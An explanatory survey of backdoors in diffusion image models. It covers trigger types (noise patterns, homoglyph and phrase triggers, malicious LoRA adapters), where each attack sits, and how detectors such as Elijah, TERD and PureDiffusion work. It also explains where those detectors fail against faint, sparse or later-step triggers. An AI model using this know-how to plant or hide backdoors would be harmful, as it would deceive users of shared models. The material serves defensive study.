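# Detecting backdoors in diffusion models, including backdoors spread across several components

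## What is a backdoor in a diffusion model, and where in the system can it sit?

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. The best-known example is Stable Diffusion, an openly released system that turns written prompts into images. A backdoor in such a model is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition its author chose, called the trigger. What the model produces in response is called the target. Without the trigger, the model generates normal images of the usual quality, so someone who tries it briefly probably won't notice the backdoor.

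Few users train diffusion models themselves. In *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, Truong, Dang and Le (2024) explain that this leaves them exposed because the training data comes from open sources that may contain poisoned examples, and because trained models circulate freely on sites such as Hugging Face, where an attacker can upload an altered copy. Many downloads are only parts of a system. People swap in a different text encoder, or add a small file that makes the model imitate one illustrator's style. Each piece may come from a different stranger, so anyone looking for a backdoor has to know what each one does.

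### From noise to picture

Training is simple to describe: take a picture, mix in a known amount of Gaussian noise, and have a network predict the noise. Generation runs the other way. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), the paper on which most later systems build, gives this rule for a single step:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - c_t\,\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad \text{with } c_t = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

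Here $x_t$ is the still-noisy picture at step $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the noise in it. $\alpha_t$, slightly below 1, sets how much of a picture survives one step of noising, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$ values up to step $t$. The rule subtracts a portion of the predicted noise, set by $c_t$, then rescales the result and adds a little fresh noise $z$ of size $\sigma_t$ (none at the last step). Sampling begins at $x_T$, pure noise, and ends at $x_0$, the picture. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, gives 1,000 steps as the standard choice, with the variance of the noise added during noising going from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. If the variance rises linearly, about 0.6% of the original picture's amplitude survives all the noising steps, so pure noise is a reasonable starting point for sampling. Faster samplers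 skip steps and lose some quality.

Everything in the sampling rule except $\epsilon_\theta$ is a fixed number or a random draw, so a backdoor in a plain model of this kind has to work through the network's noise prediction. That prediction affects the image at every step. BadDiffusion, one of the first two backdoor attacks on diffusion models, changes only the network's weights and the starting noise, and leaves the sampling rule as it was (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022, *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*).

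### One prompt through the pipeline

The pipeline is the assembled system that turns random noise and a prompt, such as "a boat on a lake", into an image. A component is any part of the pipeline that people distribute separately.

The prompt goes first to the text encoder. A tokenizer splits the text into words or pieces of words and looks up each one's number in a fixed dictionary, and the encoder then turns those numbers into vectors called embeddings (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2023, *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*). Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions.

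The pipeline draws its starting noise at less than full picture size, because denoising every pixel takes a lot of compute. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reduces this with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers (the latent) and reconstructs the picture from it. All the denoising takes place on the latent. With a downsampling factor of 8, one of several tested, a 512-by-512 picture becomes a 64-by-64 grid.

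The denoiser does this work. In Stable Diffusion it is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input and then expands it again; other systems use a transformer. The prompt reaches it through cross-attention layers, where the half-finished picture supplies queries $Q$, one for each position, and the text supplies keys $K$ and values $V$, one of each for every token:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,\tau(y),\quad V = W_V\,\tau(y)$$

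Here $\tau(y)$ is the sequence of embeddings of prompt $y$, $\varphi(z_t)$ is the denoiser's internal representation of the latent at step $t$, and $d$ is the length of a query. The three $W$ matrices are learned weights. Multiplying queries by keys scores how well each position matches each token. The softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the values. Plotting one token's weights over all positions gives an attention map. The map for "boat" should show a bright patch roughly where the boat will appear.

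In practice, the denoiser makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them so the picture follows the text more closely. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder runs once to turn the latent into pixels.

Two optional components can change this course. One is a LoRA adapter, a small file of weight changes that teaches a base model a subject or a style. "Low-rank" means that the file stores each change as the product of two thin matrices. For a 768-by-768 weight matrix and a rank of 8, the thin matrices hold about 12,000 numbers in total, compared with about 590,000 in the full matrix. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary adapter with about 11 million weights for comparison, and they put the base model, Stable Diffusion v1.5, at 860 million.

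A ControlNet lets the user steer the layout with a second input, such as an outline drawing, a human pose or a map labelling what each region contains. *Controllable Text-to-Image Generation with GPT-4* (2023) describes it as a trainable copy of the denoiser's twelve encoding blocks and middle block, attached to a base model whose weights stay locked. The layers that join the copy to the original start with all their weights at zero, so the copy contributes nothing at the beginning of training. According to *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), this keeps harmful noise out of the original model.

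### Triggers and targets

An attacker who releases a backdoored model wants users to mistake it for a good one. BadDiffusion assumes that the user downloads a model, computes a standard quality score such as FID (which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures), and accepts the model if the score matches the advertised one. A backdoored model can pass this test because the test never includes the trigger.

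Some triggers sit in the starting noise. In *BadDiffusion*, adding an eyeglasses pattern to the noise makes a generator of celebrity faces return the same picture of a cat every time. *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) uses either an image of Hello Kitty blended faintly into all of the noise or a white square placed in one corner of it. Someone has to supply the noise to activate this kind of trigger, so a person who only types prompts will not set it off by accident.

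Text triggers, by contrast, can appear in any user's prompt. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) replaces a Latin "o" with a Cyrillic letter that looks identical but has a different character code. With that letter in the prompt, a request for a boat on a lake produces an image of the singer Rick Astley. Ordinary phrases can also be triggers. In *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), "beautiful cat" produces a gun, but the attack preserves the normal meanings of "beautiful" and "cat" when they appear separately. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes word triggers from sentence-structure triggers and adds a third kind, a meaning made up of a subject, an action, an object and a scene, which activates the backdoor however the user phrases it. The trigger can also be the presence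 of another component.

For targets, the most useful sorting comes from Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences. Four kinds cover the attacks they took from the literature:

- A fixed image, such as BadDiffusion's cat, which replaces whatever the model would otherwise have drawn.
- An object swap. In BadT2I, an attack by Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, a triggered prompt about a dog sitting in an overturned umbrella yields a cat in the umbrella.
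- A patch, meaning a preset pattern that covers part of an otherwise normal picture or lies faintly over all of it. BadT2I has a version that does this too.
- A style, for instance a picture that comes out in the manner of Picasso when the prompt asked for nothing of the sort.

Lin and colleagues propose a fifth kind, an added object that leaves the rest of the scene alone. The scheme's categories are somewhat imprecise. TrojDiff is listed under fixed images, yet two of that attack's three variants produce varied pictures from a chosen class, such as one category of object. This distinction matters for detection. A fixed image is recognizable by its repetition once somebody has the trigger, whereas pictures of a chosen class or in a chosen style can differ from one another about as much as normal output does.

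### Which component each attack alters

The attacks below each place the whole backdoor in one component. All but the last date from 2022 to 2024 and are old by now, though they include seven of the nine attacks in the BackdoorDM benchmark. One of them, VillanDiffusion (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023), has not been mentioned yet. It extended noise triggers to more types of diffusion model and samplers, and added triggers in the caption.

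| Attack | What it alters | Where the trigger goes |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion (Chou and colleagues, 2022) | Denoiser | Starting noise |
| Rickrolling (Struppek and colleagues, 2022) | Text encoder | Prompt |
| TrojDiff (Chen and colleagues, 2023) | Denoiser | Starting noise |
| VillanDiffusion (Chou and colleagues, 2023) | Denoiser | Starting noise or prompt |
| BadT2I (Zhai and colleagues, 2023) | Denoiser | Prompt |
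| Personalization backdoors (Huang and colleagues, 2023) | Text encoder or denoiser, depending on the variant | Prompt |
| EvilEdit (Wang and colleagues, 2024) | Key and value matrices in the denoiser's cross-attention | Prompt |
| MasqLoRA (Lyu and colleagues, 2026) | LoRA adapter | Prompt |

The location of the trigger is weak evidence of the location of the backdoor. A strange word in a prompt might act through the text encoder, which then passes a misleading embedding to a clean denoiser. Or the encoder might be clean and the denoiser might respond wrongly to a correct embedding, as in BadT2I and the caption triggers of VillanDiffusion. Huang and colleagues built one backdoor of each sort and found that the one that adds a new entry to the encoder's dictionary worked more reliably. The one that retrains the denoiser produced the target only some of the time, because the model still associated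 the trigger phrase with its ordinary meaning.

Researchers have disagreed somewhat over how much harm an altered text encoder can do. It can redirect a prompt to anything the denoiser can already draw, but Zhai and colleagues object that it leaves the diffusion process untouched and so has limited power to tamper with images. Their objection seems right for a patch of exact pixels, which is hard to request in words. Struppek and colleagues point out that other systems, such as image search, reuse the same encoders, usually without any retraining that might remove the backdoor.

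Backdoors vary widely in how much of the model they alter. EvilEdit changes 2.2% of the model's parameters, all of them in the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. MasqLoRA changes no weights in the base model's file. Its adapter, when loaded, makes "cool car" produce a cat, while "car" still produces a car. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, Lyu and colleagues found that the trigger produced the target in 99.8% of cases. An adapter they trained in the ordinary way on the same kind of poisoned data did so in only 5.4%, so adapters are not trivially easy to subvert. A single component can also alter more than one network. MasqLoRA's adapter is one file with one author, but it changes both the text encoder and the denoiser, so a check that covers only one of them would miss the changes to the other.

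None of the eight attacks touches the autoencoder.

### Why detectors for image classifiers do not carry over

Research on backdoors began with classifiers, for which good detectors exist. A classifier assigns each picture one of a limited list of labels, and a backdoor makes it give pictures containing the trigger a label the attacker chose. For each label, a defender can search for the smallest change that, when applied to any picture, makes the classifier assign that label. If one label needs a far smaller change than the others, it is probably the attacker's target, and the change approximates the trigger.

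To search for a trigger, a defender needs some measure of success, and there is no obvious way to define one without knowing the target. The defender can't try each possible label in turn, because a diffusion model outputs a picture. If the target is a fixed image, the defender would have to guess every value in it, which means 196,608 numbers for a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels. If the target is an object swap or a style, there is no single correct picture to search for.

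The input also makes detection harder. A noise trigger is harder to see than a white square in the corner of a photograph, because it is covered by Gaussian noise in an input that was never meant to look like anything. *TERD* (2024), a defence against noise triggers, assumes that the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target, each an array the size of a full image. Lin and colleagues also note that a diffusion model runs over many time steps, takes several types of input and consists of several networks. They conclude that classifier defences cannot be applied directly to diffusion models, although the idea of working back from a model to its trigger can still be used in a changed form.

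### What a detector examines, and what access it needs

Model-level detection decides whether a model contains a backdoor. It can run before anyone uses the model, but it has to work without access to the trigger. Input-level detection decides whether a particular prompt or noise input is activating a backdoor. It can use the trigger as evidence, but it has to run on every request, and a single miss lets the model produce the backdoor's target output. Component inspection checks one component, alone or with clean partners, before it goes into the pipeline. This suits the way people download components, but it assumes that an altered component misbehaves even when no other component is altered. That assumption is false for combination-only backdoors, which stay inactive unless somebody loads two or more altered components together.

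Papers use the terms "input-level" and "model-level" differently. Lin and colleagues use "input-level" for detecting both bad inputs and bad models, and "model-level" only for methods that remove a backdoor.

Detectors also differ in the access they require. The most demanding need the weights, for instance to compute how a slight change in the input would change the output, which is the basis of any efficient search for a trigger. Others need only the intermediate values from a run (attention maps, neuron activations, and the noise prediction at each step). The least demanding need only prompts and finished images. Chen and colleagues describe prominent detectors for text triggers that fit the last two groups. T2IShield looks for abnormal attention maps and NaviT2I looks for unusual activations in the early steps, while UFID alters the prompt slightly and measures how much the resulting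 images vary.

Someone who has downloaded a model has all three kinds of access. A customer of an online image service usually has only the outputs, although the company running the service could examine everything. Someone with access to the weights does not necessarily have a clean copy of the same model for comparison, and if the model comes from an unknown author, a clean copy may not exist.

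### How attacks and detectors are scored

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered cases in which the target appears. When the target is a fixed image, this is easy to check by comparing pixels. TrojDiff's pictures differed from the intended one by a mean squared error of around 0.0001. For other targets, such as a cat, a person or model has to judge whether the picture contains the target. Lyu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose AI model, while Lin and colleagues used both GPT-4o and an image classifier. Struppek and colleagues doubted that a success rate could easily describe what a backdoored image generator does, and first measured how similar the embeddings of triggered prompts become. Comparing success rates from different judges and test prompts requires some caution. EvilEdit reached up to 100% in its original paper and 98.3% when Lyu and colleagues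 tested it again, but results won't always agree this closely.

Attack success rate (ASR) measures the attack, but it can also affect a detector's score. When a triggered prompt fails to produce the target, the detector may have little abnormal to find, yet the test still counts the unflagged prompt as a miss.

Three other measures describe the detector. Suppose a test contains 100 triggered and 100 harmless prompts, and the detector flags 90 of the triggered ones and 20 of the harmless ones. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags, here 20%. Recall, the share of triggered inputs that it flags, is 90%. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 90 out of 110, or about 82%. F1 combines the last two as their harmonic mean:

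$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which gives about 0.86 in this case, and would give something else if the share of triggered prompts in the test were different.

These numbers all depend on a threshold, because most detectors compute a score for each input and flag those that score above the threshold. A common way to set it is to run harmless prompts, known as calibration prompts, through the suspect pipeline and see what scores are normal. AUROC needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC is the better measure of whether a signal exists at all, but it can overstate how useful a detector is in practice, because the threshold may still be badly set and even a low FPR can produce many false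 alarms. At a service that handles a million harmless prompts a day, an FPR of 1% means 10,000 false alarms a day.

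## Can a trigger hidden in the starting noise be recovered from the model?

A trigger hidden in the starting noise can often be recovered if it is a bold pattern, such as a white square or a stop sign. Several methods reconstruct the trigger from a suspect model, and the papers that introduced them report detecting nearly every backdoored model tested. Faint triggers are harder to recover. In tests published in 2026, three of these methods detected none of the models with the faintest triggers.

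In trigger inversion, the defender adds an arbitrary pattern to the starting noise and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model's response resembles a backdoored model's response to its trigger. The defender has no label to check and doesn't know the backdoor's target, so they judge success by the trigger's effect on the noise prediction.

### The shift that a trigger leaves in the noise prediction

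In ordinary training, noising turns a picture into standard Gaussian noise, whose values average zero. An attacker who wants a noise trigger adds another noising process, which begins at the target and ends in Gaussian noise centred on the trigger $r$. *TERD* puts BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion into one formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

$$x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t\,\epsilon + c_t\, r$$

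Here $x_0$ is the target and $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. The coefficients $a_t$ and $b_t$ come from the model's ordinary noise schedule, so a defender knows them. The attacker chooses $c_t$, which rises from 0 at the target to 1 at the noisy end.

Generation reverses this. A backdoored denoiser starts with noise containing the whole trigger and has to finish with a picture containing none of it, so it must remove some of the trigger at every step. With the ordinary sampling rule, only the noise prediction can do this. The predictions average to roughly zero over many samples of clean starting noise, because the noise is positive as often as negative, but over triggered samples they average to a scaled copy of the trigger, $\lambda_t r$. A defender can search for a pattern with this property without knowing anything about the target.

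An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, built the first detector for backdoored diffusion models on this idea. Their search looks for the pattern $\tau$ that minimises

$$\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,[M(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)] - \lambda\tau\,\big\|$$

where $M$ is the denoiser, $T$ is the step at which generation begins, and $\mathbb{E}_\epsilon$ is the average over noise samples. The loss is small when the average prediction is a copy of the added pattern, shrunk by the factor $\lambda$. (An all-zero pattern would also satisfy this in any model. The search starts elsewhere, from random values between 0 and 1.) Elijah uses only step $T$ because the input there is plain Gaussian noise, while at any later step the defender would first have to run the model to find out what its half-denoised inputs look like.

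The value of $\lambda$ was a guess. An and colleagues tried values between 0 and 1 on some of their models and kept 0.5, which gave the best detection. It turned out to be a good guess for BadDiffusion. Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion*, matched the amount of trigger added in each noising step to the amount removed in the corresponding denoising step. Their result simplifies to

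$$\lambda_t \approx \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

With the standard schedule, $\bar{\alpha}_T$ is almost 0 and $\alpha_T$ is 0.98, so $\lambda_T$ is about 0.50. *TERD* gives the limit as 1 and treats Elijah's 0.5 as a compromise between attacks, but a limit of 1 would require $\alpha_T$ to be near 0. The objection to Elijah's value is stronger for TrojDiff, which uses a separate sampling rule for triggered noise. In *TERD*'s analysis of TrojDiff, the network's prediction contains no share of the trigger, but Truong and Le derive a nonzero share for the same attack.

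### From a recovered pattern to a verdict

The search always returns some pattern, even from a clean model, so the defender still has to decide whether the pattern is a real trigger. Elijah adds the pattern to 16 samples of noise, generates 16 images, and computes two scores. The uniformity score is the average distance between pairs of images, which should be small if they are all copies of one target. Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and is high for images that look like static. A clean model has never trained on shifted noise, so it usually turns such noise into noisy images that differ from one another.

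An and colleagues tried two ways of setting the cut-off. If the defender has some models with known backdoors, made by a different attack from the one under test, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) can learn from both measurements. If the defender has only clean models, each measurement gets its own cut-off, set so that 5% of the clean models would be flagged as backdoored. On 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, covering three attacks and 13 samplers, the random forest was at least 98% accurate for every attack. The cut-offs set from clean models alone did nearly as well, and their weakest result was 92%, for the uniformity score on BadDiffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes.

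The recovered patterns were usually not exact copies of the real triggers, but this mattered little because a backdoor can respond to patterns its author never chose. An and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector by suppressing the shift at step $T$, and then by introducing it only from the following step. Neither version produced a working backdoor, which they took as evidence that the shift is necessary.

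Other researchers got much worse results from Elijah. *TERD* reports that, with only clean models for reference, Elijah caught 22% of BadDiffusion models, 48% of TrojDiff models and 58% of VillanDiffusion models, and wrongly flagged between 32% and 50% of the clean ones. The paper attributes this partly to the recovered trigger, which was sometimes too inaccurate to produce the target over many denoising steps. It also notes that TrojDiff can target a whole class of pictures, so the images need not resemble one another.

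### Searching without knowing the scale

*TERD* deals with the unknown $\lambda$ by subtracting it away. Take two noise samples, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, add the same candidate trigger to both, and compare the denoiser's errors:

$$\big\|\,[F(x_t(\epsilon_1,r),t)-\epsilon_1]-[F(x_t(\epsilon_2,r),t)-\epsilon_2]\,\big\| - \eta\,\|r\|$$

$F$ is the noise prediction. With the true trigger, each error should be the same multiple of $r$, so the difference is zero whatever that multiple is. The last term, with a small weight $\eta$, rewards larger patterns to keep the search from settling on zero.

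$x_t$ still depends on the target picture, which is unknown. *TERD* first restricts the search to the noisiest 1% of steps, where so little of the picture remains that random noise can replace it. After 3,000 rounds, the method generates an image from the rough trigger in ten steps, uses that image as a provisional target, and refines the trigger for another 1,000 rounds. The whole search took 11 to 25 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 30 to 54 hours to train the models.

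*TERD*'s verdict depends only on the recovered trigger, so the backdoor's targets can vary. For each value $r_i$ in the recovered trigger array, *TERD* computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between noise centred on $r_i$ and standard noise. If the spread is unchanged, this is $r_i^2/2$. A trigger covering the whole image gives a high mean divergence across the array, while a small patch may barely affect the mean but gives a high variance. For a clean model, the recovered trigger should be near zero, so both the mean and variance should be low. When only clean models are available for reference, *TERD* flags anything more than three standard deviations above their average.

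*TERD* made no errors on 100 clean and 120 backdoored CIFAR-10 models. The same thresholds worked on larger pictures of faces, which is useful because training reference models at that size takes a lot of compute.

### Checking one sample of noise

Once the defender has a trigger, each new noise input can go through a quick test, which makes this one of the few methods that work at both model level and input level. *TERD* computes how likely the input is under the ordinary distribution $N(0, I)$ and under the recovered one, $N(r, \gamma^2 I)$, and rejects it if the recovered one fits better. The number $\gamma$ is the spread of the triggered noise. It equals 1 for BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, and the comparison then reduces to

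$$\log\frac{p(\epsilon \mid r)}{p(\epsilon \mid 0)} = r\cdot\epsilon - \tfrac{1}{2}\|r\|^2$$

with rejection whenever the result is positive.

Suppose the input had only four values and the trigger were $r = (1, 1, 0, 0)$, so that $\tfrac{1}{2}\|r\|^2 = 1$. A clean sample might be $(0.3, -0.8, 1.1, -0.2)$. Its dot product with $r$ is $0.3 - 0.8 = -0.5$, and subtracting 1 gives a log ratio of $-1.5$. The sample is about 4.5 times as likely under the ordinary distribution, so it passes the test. Adding the trigger gives $(1.3, 0.2, 1.1, -0.2)$, with a dot product of 1.5 and a log ratio of $+0.5$. The new sample is about 1.6 times as likely under the triggered distribution, so the test rejects it.

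With only four values, this test would misjudge about a quarter of samples. A CIFAR-10 input has 3,072 values. If a trigger shifted each of them by only 0.1, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, a defender who knew the trigger exactly would misjudge about 0.3% of samples. With a shift of 0.2, there would be almost no errors. *TERD* classified all 50,000 samples correctly, taking under 0.003 seconds for each.

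TrojDiff's triggered noise also has a smaller spread than ordinary noise, because $\gamma$ is less than 1. *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input* (2026) gives TrojDiff's starting distribution as $N(\mu, \gamma^2 I)$, where $\mu$ is $(1-\gamma)$ times the trigger image. With a whole-image trigger and $\gamma$ set to 0.6, as in *TERD*'s tests, the difference in spread is visible. A value of $-1.2$ is unremarkable in ordinary noise, but it is more than two and a half standard deviations from the mean at a point where the triggered noise has a mean of 0.4. A larger $\gamma$ makes triggered noise harder to distinguish from ordinary noise, but it also weakens the trigger.

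There is a limit to how closely triggered noise can resemble clean noise if the backdoor is to work reliably. A denoiser that almost always produces the target from triggered noise, and almost never from clean noise, must be separating the two. A likelihood comparison with the right trigger can separate them at least as well. *TERD*'s stress test is consistent with this. Shrinking the trigger to a tenth of its strength made detection worse, but the overlap between the two distributions also visibly damaged the model's ordinary pictures. The input test is therefore sound, provided the defender can recover $r$.

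### Harder triggers and varied targets

Truong and Le found that recovery was much less reliable than one would expect from the perfect scores. Their framework, PureDiffusion, extends Elijah's search to the first 50 denoising steps, with a separately calculated $\lambda_t$ for each. A defender who knows the noise schedule can calculate these values from a formula, but the formula depends on which attack the defender assumes. Otherwise, the defender can put a known backdoor into a copy of the suspect model and measure the values there, because they hardly vary between triggers. A second search then refines the pattern by requiring different noise samples to move towards the same result, much as *TERD* does. The earlier conference version, *PureDiffusion* (2024), had a single search objective and reported comparisons only with Elijah.

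Used alone, the shift-based search recovered triggers that produced the target 93% of the time but looked little like the originals. The consistency search recovered triggers closer to the originals, but they worked only 73% of the time. Running the two searches in sequence kept the high success rate and improved the resemblance.

PureDiffusion runs one test on generated images and another on the recovered trigger, and flags a model if either is positive. The generation-based test measures how varied the images are, and is positive if adding the trigger reduces the average distance between them at least fivefold. The trigger-based test is *TERD*'s KL comparison. Truong and Le checked each test against an attack chosen to defeat it. When the backdoor had three different targets, the generation-based test caught 52% of the models and the trigger-based test caught 97%. When the trigger closely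 resembled Gaussian noise, the generation-based test caught 97% and the trigger-based test caught 24%. Together, the tests caught about 98% of the models in the first case and about 97% in the second.

The false positive rates in this experiment are puzzling because the combined test wrongly flagged about 1% of clean models in each case, while one of its two parts alone flagged about 7%. When a flag from either part is enough to flag a model, the combined rate can't be lower than either part's rate unless the thresholds or the models changed between runs. The gain in detection is plausible, but it probably comes with more false alarms than the published figures show.

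The table gives the share of backdoored models that each method detected in Truong and Le's tests. The main comparison used 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. "Default" triggers are the ones supplied with the attacks, such as a grey box, and "difficult" triggers include warning signs and a large stop sign.

| Attack and triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, default | 89% | 96% | 100% |
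| BadDiffusion, difficult | 25% | 12% | 93% |
| TrojDiff, default | 43% | 93% | 100% |
| TrojDiff, difficult | 16% | 65% | 98% |
| VillanDiffusion, default | 12% | 89% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion, difficult | 8% | 6% | 76% |

Elijah also flagged between 13% and 53% of the clean models, so some of its successes are weak evidence that it can detect backdoors. *TERD* had few false alarms and failed mostly by missing backdoors. A large stop sign is not a subtle trigger, so *TERD*'s 100% scores evidently depended on the small set of patterns in its tests. The share of poisoned training pictures may matter too. *TERD* reports perfect detection with as little as 2% of the training data poisoned, but Truong and Le found that both older methods struggled to recover a small stop sign when around 10% was poisoned.

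*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a search that doesn't rely on the shift. It looks for a pattern that makes the model's images alike, and flags the model if enough of them are near-duplicates. The researchers found that clean models also have such patterns, which they call natural triggers, but these usually lead to meaningless images such as static or plain black. Their search therefore favours images with a moderate amount of detail. Its accuracy was close to 100% on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models. As with Elijah, widely varied targets would be a problem for this kind of test.

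### Triggers that the search cannot find

*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that Elijah recovered only an incorrect, noisy pattern from a model with a faint trigger. Later that year, *UIBDiffusion* presented an attack with a small, unstructured trigger that defeated both Elijah and *TERD*. Elijah missed it at every poisoning rate from 5% to 90%, and *TERD*'s input test detected none of the triggered noise. *UIBDiffusion* reports that the trigger still shifts the noise distribution, as the theory requires, but argues that the search has difficulty reconstructing a pattern with no visible structure.

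Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, tested PureDiffusion, Elijah and *TERD* against UIBDiffusion and a new attack with faint, sparse triggers. All three methods detected 0% of the backdoored models in both cases. In the same experiment, PureDiffusion detected every model backdoored with VillanDiffusion and every model whose trigger was sparse but not faint, so the method was otherwise working normally.

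PureDiffusion achieved 97% on triggers resembling Gaussian noise because the search still found a usable trigger and the generated images revealed the backdoor. With the newer triggers, the search itself fails, and neither test can compensate because both start from the recovered pattern.

A backdoor can also evade the search by shifting the denoising process only at later steps. Elijah assumes a shift at the first denoising step, and *TERD*'s initial search covers only the noisiest steps. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor whose shift appears only within a limited window of later steps and needs no trigger in the starting noise. According to the paper, the model behaves like a clean one before that window. Elijah would then have nothing to find. An and colleagues tried and failed to evade Elijah, their own detector, but all their attempts kept the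 trigger in the starting noise, so they did not rule out evasion by a later shift.

Aiken and colleagues also question whether ordinary noise triggers matter much in practice, because an attacker normally has no control over the random noise on someone else's machine. This criticism seems fair for a locally run image generator, but it is weaker where users supply a picture as part of the input. BadDiffusion has a version for inpainting (filling in a missing part of a picture) in which the trigger sits in the damaged picture, and Elijah detected that version too. But image inputs also allow triggers with no fixed pattern. In *Gungnir* (2025), the trigger is the artistic style of the input picture, which no single array $r$ describes.

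### Why prompt triggers are out of reach

All of these searches assume that the trigger is one fixed pattern in the noise. Most also assume that this pattern shifts the denoiser's prediction by a roughly constant amount, and that the denoiser carries the entire backdoor. A prompt trigger violates the first assumption because the starting noise is the same standard Gaussian noise whether or not the prompt contains the trigger. The true value of $r$ is therefore zero, so an accurate search would return zero and *TERD*'s test would pass the model as clean. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* states that Elijah cannot be applied to its own attack on conditional models (those that take some input besides noise), because nothing shifts the noise.

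A defender also can't simply run the same search over prompts. Elijah's loss compares the added pattern with the noise prediction value by value, which works because both are arrays of the same size. A prompt's embeddings have a different size and meaning, and the denoiser does not gradually subtract them from the picture. A search for repetitive output, like the one in *Diff-Cleanse*, works without this comparison, but it would find little repetition if the backdoor swaps one object and lets the rest of the scene vary.

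The developers of these methods knew about the restriction. Truong and Le limit PureDiffusion to attacks on the U-Net and exclude text encoders. *TERD* excludes prompt triggers on the grounds that cleaning the text encoder or having a person inspect the input would easily stop them, and Jiang and colleagues give a similar reason. That may be true of Rickrolling, which alters the encoder and uses an odd character as its trigger, but it is not true of EvilEdit, which leaves the encoder unchanged and uses a trigger as ordinary as "beautiful cat".

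## Do attention maps and neuron activations give away a triggered prompt?

Attention maps and neuron activations usually reveal a triggered prompt if the trigger changes the whole image. The signs are much fainter if the backdoor only swaps one object, or if the trigger is a sentence structure with no unusual word. A 2026 comparison tested seven detectors on one backdoor of each of these two harder kinds. Even the best detector misjudged 27% of the prompts for the object swap and 35% for the sentence structure.

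The detectors in this section run each incoming prompt through at least one denoising step and examine the attention maps or neuron activations inside the denoiser. Unlike the searches for noise triggers, they don't try to recover the trigger. They all depend on the assumptions that the trigger is part of the prompt, that it leaves a trace in the text conditioning, through which the prompt steers the denoiser, and that harmless prompts sent through the same model look normal.

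### One token that takes over the attention maps

With a harmless prompt, the attention maps of different words highlight different parts of the image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *T2IShield* that when a backdoor from Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion is active, the maps of all the words take on nearly the same shape. Their explanation is that a trigger can force one particular picture only by suppressing what the other words would have contributed.

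T2IShield has two tests for this effect. Both start by averaging each token's map over all 50 denoising steps. The simpler one, Frobenius Norm Threshold Truncation (FTT), measures how far the maps lie from their common mean:

$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big\|M^{(i)}-\bar{M}\big\|_F$$

Here $M^{(i)}$ is the averaged map of token $i$, $\bar{M}$ is the mean of all $L$ maps, and the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. $F$ is small when the maps are nearly alike, and the test flags any prompt with $F$ below 2.5.

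The other test, Covariance Discriminant Analysis (CDA), keeps more detail because a single number can't describe how the maps differ. It compresses each map to 20 numbers and computes the covariance matrix of those numbers across the tokens. It then takes the matrix logarithm, because covariance matrices don't behave like ordinary vectors (subtracting one from another may not give a covariance matrix). Finally, linear discriminant analysis finds the direction that best separates harmless from triggered examples.

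Setting up either test requires triggered examples. Wang and colleagues used 3,000 harmless prompts written by real users and 3,000 triggered ones for setup, then tested on the same number of new prompts with different triggers and targets. FTT reached an F1 of 0.95 on Rickrolling and 0.78 on VillanDiffusion, and CDA reached 0.91 and 0.87, respectively.

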